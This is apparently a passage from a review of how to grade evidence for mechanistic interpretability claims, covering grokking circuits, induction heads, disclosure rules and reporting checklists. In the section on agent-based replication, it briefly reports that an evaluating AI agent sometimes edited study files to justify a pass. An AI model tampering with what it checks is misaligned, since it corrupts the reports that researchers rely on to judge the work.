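A confirmed prediction is strong evidence only if it would probably have failed had the explanation been wrong. Mechanistic Validity borrows this idea from the philosopher Karl Popper. If researchers find a circuit by activation patching and then check it by activation patching, the circuit has only passed the test that selected it. A prediction about the model's behaviour on new prompts is more likely to fail if the explanation is wrong.

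Triangulation provides weaker evidence when the methods tend to make the same errors. Suppose that each of two methods supports 80 percent of true claims and 20 percent of false ones. One positive result has a likelihood ratio of 4. Two positive results have a ratio of 16 if the methods err independently, but 4 if they always err together.

Two methods can also agree because both pick out heads that matter for every task. Mechanistic Validity therefore recommends comparing tasks as well as methods. Suppose a patching method and a weight-based method agree on 60 percent of the heads for indirect objects. If the patching result for indirect objects overlaps just as much with the weight-based result for a different task, the agreement is no evidence of a circuit for indirect objects.

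### A network that adds

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, which means giving the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 and 20 give 7. The network had four attention heads and 512 neurons, and it trained on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It memorised those pairs within about 1,400 passes through the data but didn't get the other pairs right until around 10,000. Researchers call this kind of delayed jump in accuracy "grokking".

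The network treats numbers as positions on a circle. If 113 steps make a full turn, then 100 steps followed by 20 more end at the same place as 7 steps. At frequency $k$, the number $a$ has the angle $\theta_a = w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. The embeddings supply the sine and cosine of each number's angle, and the attention and neuron layers combine them:

$$\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b) = \cos\theta_a\cos\theta_b - \sin\theta_a\sin\theta_b$$

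The network then scores every possible answer $c$:

$$\text{score}(c) \approx \sum_k \alpha_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 at the right answer, but wrong answers can come close. At frequency $k=14$, an answer that is off by 8 gets 0.998. At $k=35$ the same wrong answer gets −0.990, so the two cosines add up to about 0.008 for that answer and 2 for the right one. The network uses five frequencies.

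Evidence from the weights, activations and ablations supports this account. The weights that turn neuron activity into scores consist almost entirely of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Along each direction, a single sine or cosine of $a+b$ explains 93 to 98 percent of the variance in neuron activity. When Nanda and colleagues removed the ten directions, the loss (the penalty for giving the right answer a low probability) rose from almost zero to 5.27, higher than the 4.73 expected from guessing evenly among 113 answers. When they kept only those directions, the loss halved. Together, the two ablations show that the directions are necessary and sufficient in this network.

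If the network builds the algorithm gradually during training, its five frequencies should start to matter before accuracy on new pairs jumps. Nanda and colleagues tracked how much worse the network did on its training pairs without those frequencies. That harm began to grow after about 1,400 passes, but the loss on new pairs didn't drop sharply until after 9,400. However, they identified the frequencies from the finished network and acknowledge that they can't predict when a jump will come.

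Four more networks with different random starting points were a better test of the original account. Each used three or four frequencies, mostly different from the original five. Removing those frequencies made every network perform worse than chance, and removing all other frequencies improved every network's performance. The account could easily have failed this test, although the researchers don't report registering a prediction.

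### Whether the network deserves the top tier

In *Verdict Tier 5*, Mechanistic Validity gives this network as an example of a Validated claim, but some of its reasons don't hold up. It counts the periodicity of the network's confidence as a new prediction. Periodicity was an early, surprising observation that Nanda and colleagues used to support the algorithm, so it can't also count as an advance prediction.

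The tier also requires an account of every component, but only 433 of the 512 neurons had more than 85 percent of their variance explained by a single frequency. The account also omits a connection that bypasses the neurons. Removing that connection tripled or quadrupled the loss, depending on the kind of ablation, though the loss was so small that accuracy didn't change. A strict grader would withhold the top tier, even though this is one of the best-supported accounts of a trained network.

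The final reason is that the mechanism "fails on multiplication", which Mechanistic Validity counts as a tested boundary. But nobody would expect a network trained only to add to multiply. Networks trained to multiply are more informative. Earlier researchers thought these used a messier algorithm because their weights contained nearly every frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a workshop paper, argues that the extra frequencies came from using a transform suited to addition. With a transform suited to multiplication, only a few frequencies remain.

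The network turns multiplication into addition by working with exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is $3^2$ and 6 is $3^3$, so adding the exponents gives 2 × 6 = $3^5$, which is 5. Multiplication is therefore outside the scope of the trained network but not of the general method.

### A second algorithm for the same task

Nanda and colleagues reported that every network they trained with weight decay (a pressure towards smaller weights) used some version of their algorithm if it generalised. Zhong and others then found a different algorithm, which they called the "pizza", and named the original the "clock". A single network could contain both.

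The pizza averages the positions of the two numbers on the circle:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(E_a+E_b) = \cos\!\Big(\frac{\pi(a-b)}{p}\Big)\Big[\cos\frac{\pi(a+b)}{p},\ \sin\frac{\pi(a+b)}{p}\Big]$$

Here $E_a$ and $E_b$ are the positions and $p$ is the modulus. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the midpoint identifies the answer. But when the two numbers are nearly opposite on the circle, the midpoint is close to the centre and the signal is weak. The clock doesn't have this weakness, so a researcher can tell the algorithms apart by comparing nearly opposite pairs with other pairs. Periodic embeddings don't distinguish the algorithms, because both start with numbers on a circle.

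The pizza algorithm shows that other networks need not add the way the original network does, but it doesn't refute the account of the original, where two attention heads multiply sines and cosines.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, treat both as versions of a more general method. Each group of neurons narrows down the answer, and the network outputs the number that fits them all. For addition modulo 91, one group might indicate that the answer leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 (3, 10, 17 and so on), and another that it leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 13 (10, 23, 36 and so on). Only 10 fits both. A prime such as 113 can't be split into smaller factors, so the network uses looser sets of numbers that are close together on a particular circle.

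This theory predicts that the number of frequencies grows with the logarithm of the modulus, so squaring the modulus should roughly double the number of frequencies. McCracken and colleagues trained clock, pizza and simpler networks on many moduli, and the counts closely followed a logarithmic curve. This result supports the general description but doesn't show whether a given network uses a clock or a pizza, so a grader would have to know which of these claims they were grading.

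### Rival explanations of group composition

Modular addition is one example of a group, a set of operations that can be combined. Another is the 120 ways to reorder five objects. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained networks to take two reorderings and identify the result of doing one after the other. They proposed that the network represents each reordering $a$ as a matrix $\rho(a)$, multiplies the matrices and scores each answer by

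$$\text{score}(c) \propto \mathrm{tr}\big(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c^{-1})\big)$$

The trace, $\mathrm{tr}$, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries and is largest for the right answer. If the matrices are rotations, this becomes the clock's formula. Two sets of matrices explained 84.8 percent of the variance in the main network's scores, and keeping only the explained part of the scores reduced the loss on new pairs by 70 percent.

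In 2024, Stander and others trained networks under the same conditions but found different circuits, based on cosets. A coset is a set of related reorderings, such as all those that move object 2 to position 4. This paper and the earlier one are the two conflicting papers in Lan and colleagues' example.

The scores couldn't settle the dispute. A check for whether object 2 ends up in position 4 can be written as a constant plus a weighted sum of entries from one of the matrices that Chughtai and colleagues found. A network that uses cosets could therefore produce the same evidence as one that multiplies matrices. Researchers had to examine how individual neurons combined the two inputs.

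Wu and others, who wrote the third paper in Lan and colleagues' example, combined the two explanations. They also tried to settle the matter by proof, using an explanation to derive a guaranteed minimum accuracy for a network. Running the network on all 14,400 pairs gives its exact accuracy but requires no understanding of how it works. An explanation that allows a shorter proof than checking every pair must capture something real about how the network gets its answers, though a rival explanation might support an equally good proof.

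### Induction heads

Induction heads, which Olsson and others described in 2022, are the best example of triangulation in language models. If a text contains "Ms Okafor" and later another "Ms", an induction head looks back at the word that followed the first "Ms" and makes the model more likely to repeat "Okafor". Mechanistic Validity lists four testable links between these heads and other observations. Each could fail separately:

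| Evidence | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| **Attention:** the head attends to the token after the previous occurrence of the current one | The pattern disappears on repeated random tokens, so the head may only know familiar phrases |
| **Composition:** a head in an earlier layer tells it which token came before each position | Ablating the earlier head leaves the attention pattern intact, and no backup head explains why |
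| **Behaviour:** the model gets better at predicting sequences it has already seen in the prompt | Ablating induction heads harms these predictions no more than ablating random heads |
| **Training:** the loss changes suddenly when the heads form | The change comes clearly before or after the heads form |

The four kinds of evidence have different weaknesses. An attention pattern may have no effect on the output, and an ablation may do general damage. A sudden change during training may coincide with the formation of some other component, but that coincidence wouldn't explain why an earlier head supplies the right information. Together, the four kinds of evidence make a good case for the Triangulated tier, at least in small models.

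Nanda and colleagues also saw a sudden drop in loss when they trained a two-layer network without neuron layers on repeated random sequences, and they attributed it to induction heads. This supports the link between the heads and training but doesn't show that they play the same role in larger models. Olsson and others described their own evidence as causal for small models without neuron layers and correlational for larger models with them. They also proposed that induction heads might account for most learning from the prompt in large models, a much broader claim than that the heads copy repeated sequences.

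### Curve detectors

Olah, Cammarata and others used several kinds of evidence in 2020 to argue that some neurons in an image network detect curves. Images optimised to activate the neurons showed curves, as did photographs that activated them most. Drawn curves also activated the neurons, and rotating a curve shifted the activity smoothly from one neuron to the next. The weights showed how the network built the curve detectors from simpler line detectors and used them to detect circles. When the researchers set the weights by hand to match their explanation, they got similar detectors.

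They presented these as seven converging arguments and didn't rank them. This suits the evidence, because the arguments address different objections. Photographs show what the neurons respond to in practice, while drawn curves rule out a response to something that merely accompanies curves, such as fur. But the seven arguments are not fully independent. Optimised images and top photographs both show only what activates a neuron very strongly, so neither would reveal that it also responds weakly to something else.

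Chughtai and colleagues note that curve detectors also appear in the early layers of many image models, implemented by similar circuits. This is good evidence that the category is real and not an accident of one network.

### Predictions fixed before the test

Bugaud's Predict-Intervene-Validate pipeline has three stages. In the first, researchers register a prediction and run a blind test. In the second, they change the mechanism directly at several strengths, with controls. In the third, they check whether the claim holds under new conditions without adjusting any settings.

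Bugaud applied the pipeline to Elman networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and update a list of internal numbers. The hypothesis concerned dimensions of this internal state that don't vary with the input. The results were:

- **Predict:** on 300 new networks, the blind prediction scored 0.97 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At the registered threshold, 97.8 percent of its positive predictions were right, and it found 92.0 percent of the true cases.
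- **Intervene:** all 393 edits to the proposed mechanism broke the behaviour.
- **Validate:** the claim held in all 160 tests at 12.5 times the original scale.

The pipeline also rejected 13 of 15 candidate hypotheses. This may be its most useful result, because it shows the thresholds can eliminate ideas a researcher thought worth testing. But only the pipeline's author appears to have applied it, and only to one mechanism in small networks.

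The method is designed for claims about populations of networks, which limits its use. A researcher can train 300 small networks in an afternoon, but a company may train only one copy of its largest model. The predictions would then have to concern new prompts or interventions on that model. *Same behavior, different mechanism* proposes using a pilot experiment to estimate how many tests a claim needs, then registering the claim with that number of tests, as in a clinical trial. Its audits extend to models with 7.6 billion parameters, though at that size a search has to find the candidate mechanisms and could miss some.

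### From toy networks to frontier models

Evidence that earns a top grade for a claim about a toy network is what GRADE calls indirect evidence for a claim about a frontier model, one of the largest and most capable of its time. Nanda and colleagues could check every possible input to their network and knew the right answer to each, but nobody can list all the prompts a chatbot might receive, and many have no single right answer.

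Chughtai and colleagues distinguish strong universality, where all networks trained on the same task learn the same circuits, from weak universality, where they follow common principles but implement them differently. Their results support only the weak form, since networks used the same general algorithm with different sets of matrices. *FlyHack* (2026) found that circuits also differed between trained versions of an artificial network whose connections follow a map of the fly's visual system. It therefore recommends stating which version a claim is about.

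Even small networks can be hard to understand. *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters that researchers have not yet fully interpreted. One family only has to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. Modular addition was a favourable case because mathematicians already had the right tool for describing the solution, Fourier analysis. The multiplication networks looked disorderly until someone chose a suitable transform, and nobody knows a suitable transform for most of what a frontier model does.

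Some findings do carry over between networks. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric identities in an image generator that had learned to add numbers shown as pictures. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) offers a way to estimate whether two models share an interpretation without first describing it. If the method works at scale, researchers could use it to check whether a toy network's mechanism also occurs in a larger model before reverse-engineering it there.

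Toy results are most useful as a source of hypotheses and methods. Someone who finds induction heads in a two-layer network knows what attention pattern to look for in a large one and which ablations to try. The finding makes it more plausible that the large model has induction heads too, but under a scheme like Mechanistic Validity that claim should still start at Proposed and be graded on its own evidence.

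## A disclosure rule and checklists in place of grades

A reader who relies on a grade has to trust the person who assigned it. Under a disclosure rule, authors state what their claim depends on, and readers judge it for themselves. Zezheng Lin and Fengming Liu propose such a rule in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, a preprint from May 2026. They borrow the idea from econometrics, the branch of economics that uses data to estimate causes and effects.

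Suppose a town fills a job-training course by lottery, and economists find that the winners later earn more than the losers. The lottery identifies the effect of the course only if officials ran it fairly and the winners didn't take jobs that the losers would otherwise have got. Economists state assumptions like these early in a paper, so critics know what to attack. They still disagree about causes, but this practice has given them a shared starting point.

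Lin and Liu want authors of interpretability papers to do five things:

1. State in the abstract whether the claim is causal or only about association.
2. If it is causal, name the strategy that identifies the cause.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons and evidence for each.
4. Put the core assumptions at risk, for example by testing them.
5. Explain how the conclusions would change if they failed.

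The preprint is inconsistent about the fourth requirement. Under its opening statement, authors must test or stress at least one core assumption. The detailed protocol covers every core assumption, but authors can satisfy it just by stating what finding would count against each one.

### Why validation is not identification

The preprint's slogan is "Validation is not identification." A validation metric, such as a circuit's faithfulness, measures what happened when researchers intervened. Identification is the argument that this result supports one mechanism over another. Lin and Liu list three assumptions that this argument depends on when the method is activation patching. The table applies them to the indirect-object circuit. Its second and third columns are illustrations based on tests of circuits, not part of Lin and Liu's template.

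| Assumption | What would count against it | What the authors could still claim |
|---|---|---|
| **Circuit completeness:** the named heads account for every causal route | Removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model has different effects | The heads are sufficient on these prompts, but the model may also use others |
| **Pathway exclusivity:** patching doesn't switch on a route that is normally inactive | The effect mostly disappears when researchers patch only the part of the signal that later components can read | The patch can control the answer, but the model may not normally work this way |
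| **Metric sufficiency:** the logit difference captures the behaviour | Different heads look important under another reasonable measure | The heads matter for this measure |

The circuit's faithfulness score doesn't establish any of the three, and the 13-head version scored even higher with half the heads left out.

The rule applies only to causal claims, so authors can avoid it by describing their results as correlations. That would be an improvement if they have found only correlations. Readers also learn what a claim assumes but still have to decide whether the assumptions are true, which is the hardest part.

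### What the two audits found

To show that the rule is needed, Lin and Liu audited ten hand-picked papers, with a single coder searching the main text. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed some assumptions informally. None tested an assumption in a way that could have refuted it, and three included a partial sensitivity analysis. Five papers used a validation metric as causal support without stating the assumptions, and three partly did so. The other two kept validation and identification separate, and both were about how methods fail.

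Ten papers are too few to show how common the problem is. Even if the ten had been chosen at random, finding no such section in any of them would be compatible with up to about 26 percent of all papers having one. Lin and Liu accept that their sample can't support an estimate.

In a second audit, two people separately coded 30 papers. Cohen's kappa measures how far their agreement exceeded chance:

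$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the share of papers on which the coders agreed, and $P_e$ is the share on which they would have agreed by chance.

| Question | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| What kind of claim does the abstract make? | 80% | 0.56 |
| Does the paper disclose its assumptions? | 57% | 0.26 |
| Does it include a test that could refute them? | 77% | 0.52 |
| Does it use a validation metric in place of identification? | 77% | 0.43 |

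The main result was that none of the 30 papers had a dedicated section on identification assumptions, but the coders saw only each paper's title, abstract, research area, venue and year. These would rarely mention such a section, so the coders would probably have recorded zero even if every paper had one. Lin and Liu defend the method as a check on what readers see first, which is reasonable for the question about abstracts. The evidence for missing sections, however, comes almost entirely from the first ten papers.

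Either 19 or 26 papers used a metric in place of identification, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the coders' disagreements. They argue that the coders' low agreement on disclosure supports their case, because it shows that papers don't state assumptions clearly. Low agreement could equally mean that the coding rules were unclear, or that an abstract contains too little information to tell.

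Lin and Liu also misdescribe some of the papers they audit. They write that Wang and colleagues patched 10 heads to find the indirect-object circuit, which has 26 heads. They record no test that could have refuted that paper's assumptions. But Wang and colleagues tested completeness, the first assumption in Lin and Liu's list, and reported that the circuit failed the test. Lin and Liu criticise the same paper for not engaging with a concern that Makelov and colleagues raised only a year later. They write that Makelov and colleagues assumed the patched direction was the sole cause of the effect, when that paper's purpose was to show how such an assumption can fail. They also write that the SAE features Bricken and others described in 2023 came from GPT-2, but those features came from a one-layer transformer.

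None of these errors changes the count of dedicated sections, but they make the single coder's other judgements less trustworthy. The case for disclosure doesn't depend on the audits, because a causal claim needs assumptions whether or not other papers state theirs.

### A checklist for circuits

Lan and colleagues, whose position paper appeared in the proceedings of the language-processing conference ACL in July 2026, include a checklist for claims to have found a minimal circuit. A circuit $C$ is minimal if removing any component $k$ makes it match the full model $M$ less well:

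$$F_D(M, C \setminus \{k\}) > F_D(M, C) \quad \text{for every } k \text{ in } C$$

Here $F_D$ measures the mismatch between the circuit and the model on a dataset $D$.

To automate the checklist, Lan and colleagues have a language model read a written explanation and mark an item as satisfied only if the text provides clear evidence for it. In their test, a toy explanation of the indirect-object circuit satisfied eight of the ten items, including evidence of necessity and sufficiency, causal interventions, comparisons with null baselines, and results on held-out data. It failed the other two because it didn't mention repeating the analysis from different random starting points or checking for ties during pruning.

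Ties matter because researchers often shrink a circuit by repeatedly removing the component that contributes least. If two heads do the same job and the circuit needs only one of them, an arbitrary choice determines which head ends up in "the" minimal circuit.

The tool checks only what the text reports, so an explanation that falsely described a control would pass. Lan and colleagues give only one toy example and no figures on how often the tool agrees with experts.

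Their invented example of a medical audit shows what a more thorough check involves. A study claims to have found the components that a model uses to label patients as urgent. Auditors approve its data, altered prompts and baselines, and they reproduce its main plots. They still reject the claim, because the study measured only the probability of the "urgent" label. Suppose patching doubles that probability from 0.2 to 0.4, but also raises the probability of "not urgent" from 0.2 to 0.4. The model is then no closer to choosing "urgent" over "not urgent". A checklist item that asked only whether the study had used causal interventions would have missed this flaw.

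Lan and colleagues don't reject grades altogether, since another appendix sketches software that would score the evidence for minimality between 0 and 1 and convert the score into a letter from A to E. They also want a public record of each claim's assumptions, so that people who follow the claim get a warning when someone refutes an assumption. Lists like those Lin and Liu ask for would make this record much easier to build.

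### Running the code

Some problems appear only when someone reruns a study. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from February, describes a system of AI agents that reruns interpretability studies. The agents run the code and look for errors. They then repeat the study from its plan and code, without seeing the report, and check whether the new numbers fall within 5 percent of the originals. They also test the finding on another model and on new data, though a single successful example is enough to pass each test.

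Bai and colleagues applied the system to 30 studies, 20 by AI agents and 10 by human researchers. Half of the AI agents' studies were replications of known results, and the other half investigated open questions. More than 90 percent of the 30 studies failed at least one check of reproducibility, and 80 percent failed at least one check of coherence, such as whether the conclusions matched the results.

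These failures varied in seriousness. An AI-written replication of the indirect-object circuit concluded that its evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis, although the circuit had recovered −4.2 percent of the model's performance. A human-written repository on removing concepts from language models lacked the code for two of the reported analyses. But a study could fail a check just because it repeated a block of code unnecessarily, which has no bearing on whether its claim is true.

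Three of the paper's authors applied the same checklist by hand, one person per study. They found 87 failures. The agents found 67 of those and another 51 that the people missed. Agents and people gave the same verdict on more than 80 percent of the checks. Agreement dropped to about 45 percent when the agents could not run the code, or could read only the report. That comparison favours the full system, because several checks concern whether the code works, which nobody can determine from a report.

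The figure of 51 extra failures is also a high estimate, because the system ran three times and counted any item with a single negative verdict as a failure. If each run wrongly failed a sound item 5 percent of the time, at least one of three independent runs would do so about 14 percent of the time. Agreement with the human verdicts rose to 89.4 percent when a majority vote was used instead. Many of the extra failures are probably real, since the human evaluators rated the agents' judgements above 4.7 out of 5, but those evaluators were assessing their own system.

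The agents missed 20 failures that people caught. One study reported an effect of +0.13 for a neuron as if it applied to all the tasks, though the figure came only from translation. In early runs, the evaluating agent sometimes edited a study's files to justify a pass, but stricter instructions mostly prevented this. A successful rerun also doesn't answer Lin and Liu's question, because repeating an experiment doesn't test the assumptions behind it.

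### Whether checklists change research

Medicine has the longest record with reporting checklists. CONSORT, which dates from 1996, lists what a report of a randomised trial should contain. *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012) reviewed 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. Trials in journals that endorsed CONSORT were reported more completely than trials in other journals on 25 of 27 measures, and five of the differences were statistically significant. For example, reports in endorsing journals were 1.81 times as likely to explain adequately how researchers had kept upcoming treatment assignments hidden (99 percent confidence interval 1.25 to 2.61).

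Journals were not randomly assigned to endorse CONSORT, so those that endorsed it may already have been more careful. Four of the review's five authors led CONSORT or worked for it. *Endorsements of five reporting guidelines for biomedical research by journals* summarises a separate review by Stevens and others, which covered nine guidelines and reached no clear conclusion about the effect of endorsement.

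Authors can also fill in a checklist inaccurately, even when the journal publishes it. Blanco, Biggane and colleagues (2018), in *Are CONSORT checklists submitted by authors*, compared checklists with published papers for 12 randomly chosen trials from three journals that required them. Six trials needed a specialised version of the checklist, and none of their authors had used it. Of the other six, only one matched its checklist on all six items the researchers examined. In one case, the authors ticked the item on hiding treatment assignments, but the paper stated only that someone had picked a card "blindly" for each participant. Twelve trials are too few to establish how common such mismatches are.

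These studies measure reporting, not the quality of the research. A report stating that patients knew which treatment they were getting is complete, but the trial is no less biased. Likewise, an interpretability paper could list every assumption behind its claim and still depend on a false one.

Machine-learning conferences adopted checklists later. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, used language models to classify 56,800 papers from five conferences. Between 2014 and 2024, the share of empirical papers with both open code and open data rose from 11 to 64 percent. Much of this change was under way before the NeurIPS conference introduced the first of the checklists in 2019. The share with open code grew by 4.2 percentage points a year before then and by 5.8 afterwards.

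Coakley and colleagues also give the yearly trend in seven kinds of documentation before and after each of five conferences introduced a checklist or similar guidance. By their figures, the trend improved in only 15 of the 35 cases. Some slowdowns were inevitable, since 91 percent of papers used open datasets by 2024. Only the trend for hardware descriptions improved at all five conferences. At NeurIPS, the share of papers with such a description grew by 0.8 percentage points a year before the change and 11.7 after it. Authors can describe their hardware in a sentence, so checklists may work best for information that takes little effort to provide. Listing assumptions also takes little effort, whereas testing one may require weeks of new experiments.

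Authors also have a reason to give the answers reviewers want. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020) reports that papers with "yes" answers on the NeurIPS checklist were often more likely to be accepted, although better papers may have had more to say yes to. Only 34 percent of reviewers found the answers useful for judging a submission. Reviewers at two language-processing conferences were more positive about a similar list. According to *Reproducibility in NLP* (2023), 17.0 percent found it very useful, 59.9 percent somewhat useful and 23.2 percent not useful. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) objects that the NeurIPS checklist "verifies intention, not execution", because someone who had fabricated results could still answer "yes" to everything.

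Lin and Liu foresee that sections on assumptions could become boilerplate, and they want reviewers to tell serious answers from perfunctory ones. Two randomised trials suggest that asking reviewers to check won't be enough. In *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness* (2023), Speich, Mann and colleagues had medical journals email some reviewers a list of the ten most important and poorly reported items. Among 243 published trial reports, those whose reviewers got the email covered 69.3 percent of the items adequately, compared with 66.6 percent for the rest (difference 2.7 points, 95 percent confidence interval −2.6 to 8.0). Among 178 published trial plans, the figures were 46.1 and 45.6 percent. The results are compatible with a small benefit, but a reminder does not replace checking the answers. For an interpretability paper, checking would mean reading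 the assumptions critically and rerunning at least some of the experiments.

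## Where the schemes disagree and what grading rewards

A graded scheme provides a rating of the evidence, which a disclosure rule leaves readers to judge for themselves. The graded schemes can give the same claim opposite ratings because they grade different things and have different rules for combining evidence.

### What each scheme grades

| Scheme | What it grades | How it combines evidence | What a good result permits |
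|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford levels | The design of a study | Takes the best design available, with adjustments | Reading that study first |
| GRADE | All the studies on one outcome | Adds and subtracts levels | Wording such as "likely has", with recommendations decided separately |
| Joshi and colleagues' ladder | The wording of a claim, compared with its method | Compares each claim with one method | Stronger verbs, such as "mediates" in place of "predicts" |
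| Mechanistic Validity | One claim, on all the evidence for it | Requires every condition for a tier | A tier label with a stated scope |
| *Understanding AI from the Inside* | A method or finding, on five dimensions | Reports the dimensions separately | A comparison with other methods |
| Lin and Liu's disclosure rule | Whether a paper states its assumptions | Leaves this to the reader | A causal claim |

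If a second research group repeats an ablation and gets the same result, the extra data could narrow the confidence interval enough to raise the rating under GRADE. Under Joshi and colleagues' codebook nothing changes, because a coder compares each claim only with the method that directly supports it. Mechanistic Validity counts a repeat of the same method as replication, not triangulation, so the repeat can't raise a claim to the fourth tier.

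Suppose a search based on the model's weights picks out different heads from a search based on patching. GRADE raters would probably call this inconsistency and lower the rating. Mechanistic Validity tells researchers to report the disagreement as a finding. The disagreement blocks the fourth tier, which requires the methods to overlap, but the conditions for the third tier don't mention it.

### Two meanings of "necessary"

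The schemes disagree most sharply over necessity. Joshi and colleagues put it on rung 3, above what patching and ablation establish. Mechanistic Validity requires it at the second tier, and sufficiency only at the third. A researcher who ablates a circuit, compares the damage with a random control and calls the circuit necessary therefore overclaims by one rung in Joshi and colleagues' codebook, but meets a second-tier requirement in Mechanistic Validity.

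The schemes use "necessary" for different findings. Mechanistic Validity calls a circuit necessary if ablating it lowers the average score by more than ablating random components does. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also uses an average. Joshi and colleagues call a circuit necessary on a particular prompt if the model's output would have been different without it.

Ranking circuits by average necessity can give the opposite order from ranking them by how many answers change when they are ablated. In an invented example, a model prefers the right answer by 4 units on each of 100 prompts. Ablating circuit A lowers that lead to 1 unit on every prompt, so A's average necessity is 0.75, but the model still gives the right answer every time. Ablating circuit B changes nothing on 80 prompts and turns the lead into −1 on the other 20. The average lead falls only to 3 units, so B's average necessity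 is 0.25, but the model now gets 20 answers wrong.

"Sufficient" has a weak and a strong sense too:

| Word | Weak sense | Strong sense |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary | Ablating the component lowers the average score (Mechanistic Validity, second tier) | On this prompt, the output would have been different without it (Joshi and colleagues, rung 3) |
| Sufficient | Changing the component shifts the average output (Joshi and colleagues, rung 2) | The component alone reproduces most of the behaviour (Mechanistic Validity, third tier) |

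The order reverses because each scheme pairs the weak sense of one word with the strong sense of the other. Joshi and colleagues' codebook also lists "No alternative achieves same behaviour" as sample evidence for a necessity test. That is closer to uniqueness, which they treat as a separate requirement elsewhere in the paper.

Mechanistic Validity justifies its order partly by what researchers usually manage to show. It reports that ablating most published circuits damages the behaviour, but that the circuits can't reproduce it alone. The indirect-object circuit is an exception. In 2022, Wang and colleagues measured how well it worked alone, and two years later Shi and colleagues provided the better evidence that it was necessary.

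Authors could avoid most of the confusion by reporting both the average fall in the score and the share of prompts on which the answer changed, and they already have the data for both. Joshi and colleagues also recommend patching in both directions, from a normal run into a corrupted one to test sufficiency and from a corrupted run into a normal one to test necessity. They call this a practical step towards closing the gap, even though their codebook would put both experiments on rung 2.

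### The same evidence under two rules

GRADE subtracts levels for each problem, while Mechanistic Validity limits a claim to what its weakest type of evidence allows. The following example uses two invented claims about circuits, rated with the same informal translation of GRADE as the indirect-object circuit.

Claim A's circuit has been tested in every way the fourth tier requires, but on so few prompts that the confidence interval for its recovery runs from 55 to 95 percent, which includes the 70 percent threshold. Claim B has a narrow interval, from 78 to 82 percent, and meets all the conditions for the third tier. But its prompts all come from templates, although the claim is about ordinary English, and the published circuit is the one that worked out of 20 tried.

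| Claim | Problems | GRADE exercise | Mechanistic Validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Imprecision | High minus one: moderate | Proposed, because the measurement is unreliable |
| B | Indirectness and publication bias | High minus two: low | Mechanistically supported |

GRADE rates A higher than B, while Mechanistic Validity does the reverse. They disagree partly because none of Mechanistic Validity's criteria covers unpublished failures, and partly because the two schemes calculate their grades differently.

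A basic result in probability helps to show when each rule is reasonable. Suppose a claim is true only if five conditions all hold, and let $p_i$ be the probability of each. However the conditions are related,

$$\max\Big(0,\ 1-\sum_{i}(1-p_i)\Big)\ \le\ P(\text{all hold})\ \le\ \min_i p_i$$

The left side subtracts every doubt from 1, as GRADE subtracts levels. The right side subtracts only the largest doubt, as the weakest-type rule does. If each of the five conditions has a probability of 0.9, the claim's probability is between 0.5 and 0.9, and it is 0.59 if the conditions are independent. The two rules thus correspond to the pessimistic and optimistic ends of this range, although neither scheme uses probabilities.

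The right end is more accurate when the problems overlap. If a measurement is unreliable, so are the necessity and sufficiency scores calculated from it, and treating those as new problems would be double counting. Template prompts and unpublished failures are separate problems, so ignoring the smaller one is too generous. A better rule for interpretability would probably allow no higher grade until the measurement is reliable, then subtract for everything else. Claim A would still get a low grade, but its researchers could fix the problem in an afternoon by running more prompts.

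### Where the medical analogy holds

Medicine ranks randomised trials highest mainly because they guard against confounding. Confounding hardly applies to experiments on a network, because a researcher can run the same prompt with and without an ablation. Ablating a circuit on a random half of the prompts and comparing them with the other half would only make the result noisier. Potts (2025) points out in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so understanding them should be much easier than understanding biological systems.

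Confounding is still a danger when researchers merely observe activations. Medical rankings are a fair guide here, since they treat uncontrolled observations with suspicion.

Medical trials also usually test a treatment in roughly the form later patients will receive, whereas an ablation puts the network into a state it may never reach by itself. For example, setting a head's output to zero is unnatural if that output is never near zero on real text. Joshi and colleagues warn that patching and steering also change how the rest of the network processes the edited value. The measured effect may then depend on where the patch came from or how strongly the researcher applied it. Randomisation can't fix this, because every edited run has the same unnatural state. Researchers can reduce the problem by using values from real prompts, trying several strengths and comparing the results with random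 edits of the same size.

Another difference is that a drug trial doesn't have to explain why the drug works. An interpretability claim usually is the explanation, and several explanations may fit the same results. If an ablation result $E$ is equally likely under explanations $H_1$ and $H_2$, then $n$ independent results of the same kind change the odds between them by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{P(E\mid H_1)}{P(E\mid H_2)}\right)^{n} = 1^n = 1$$

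A thousand more ablations would make the confidence interval very narrow but wouldn't help researchers choose between the explanations. For that, they need a test where the explanations predict different results.

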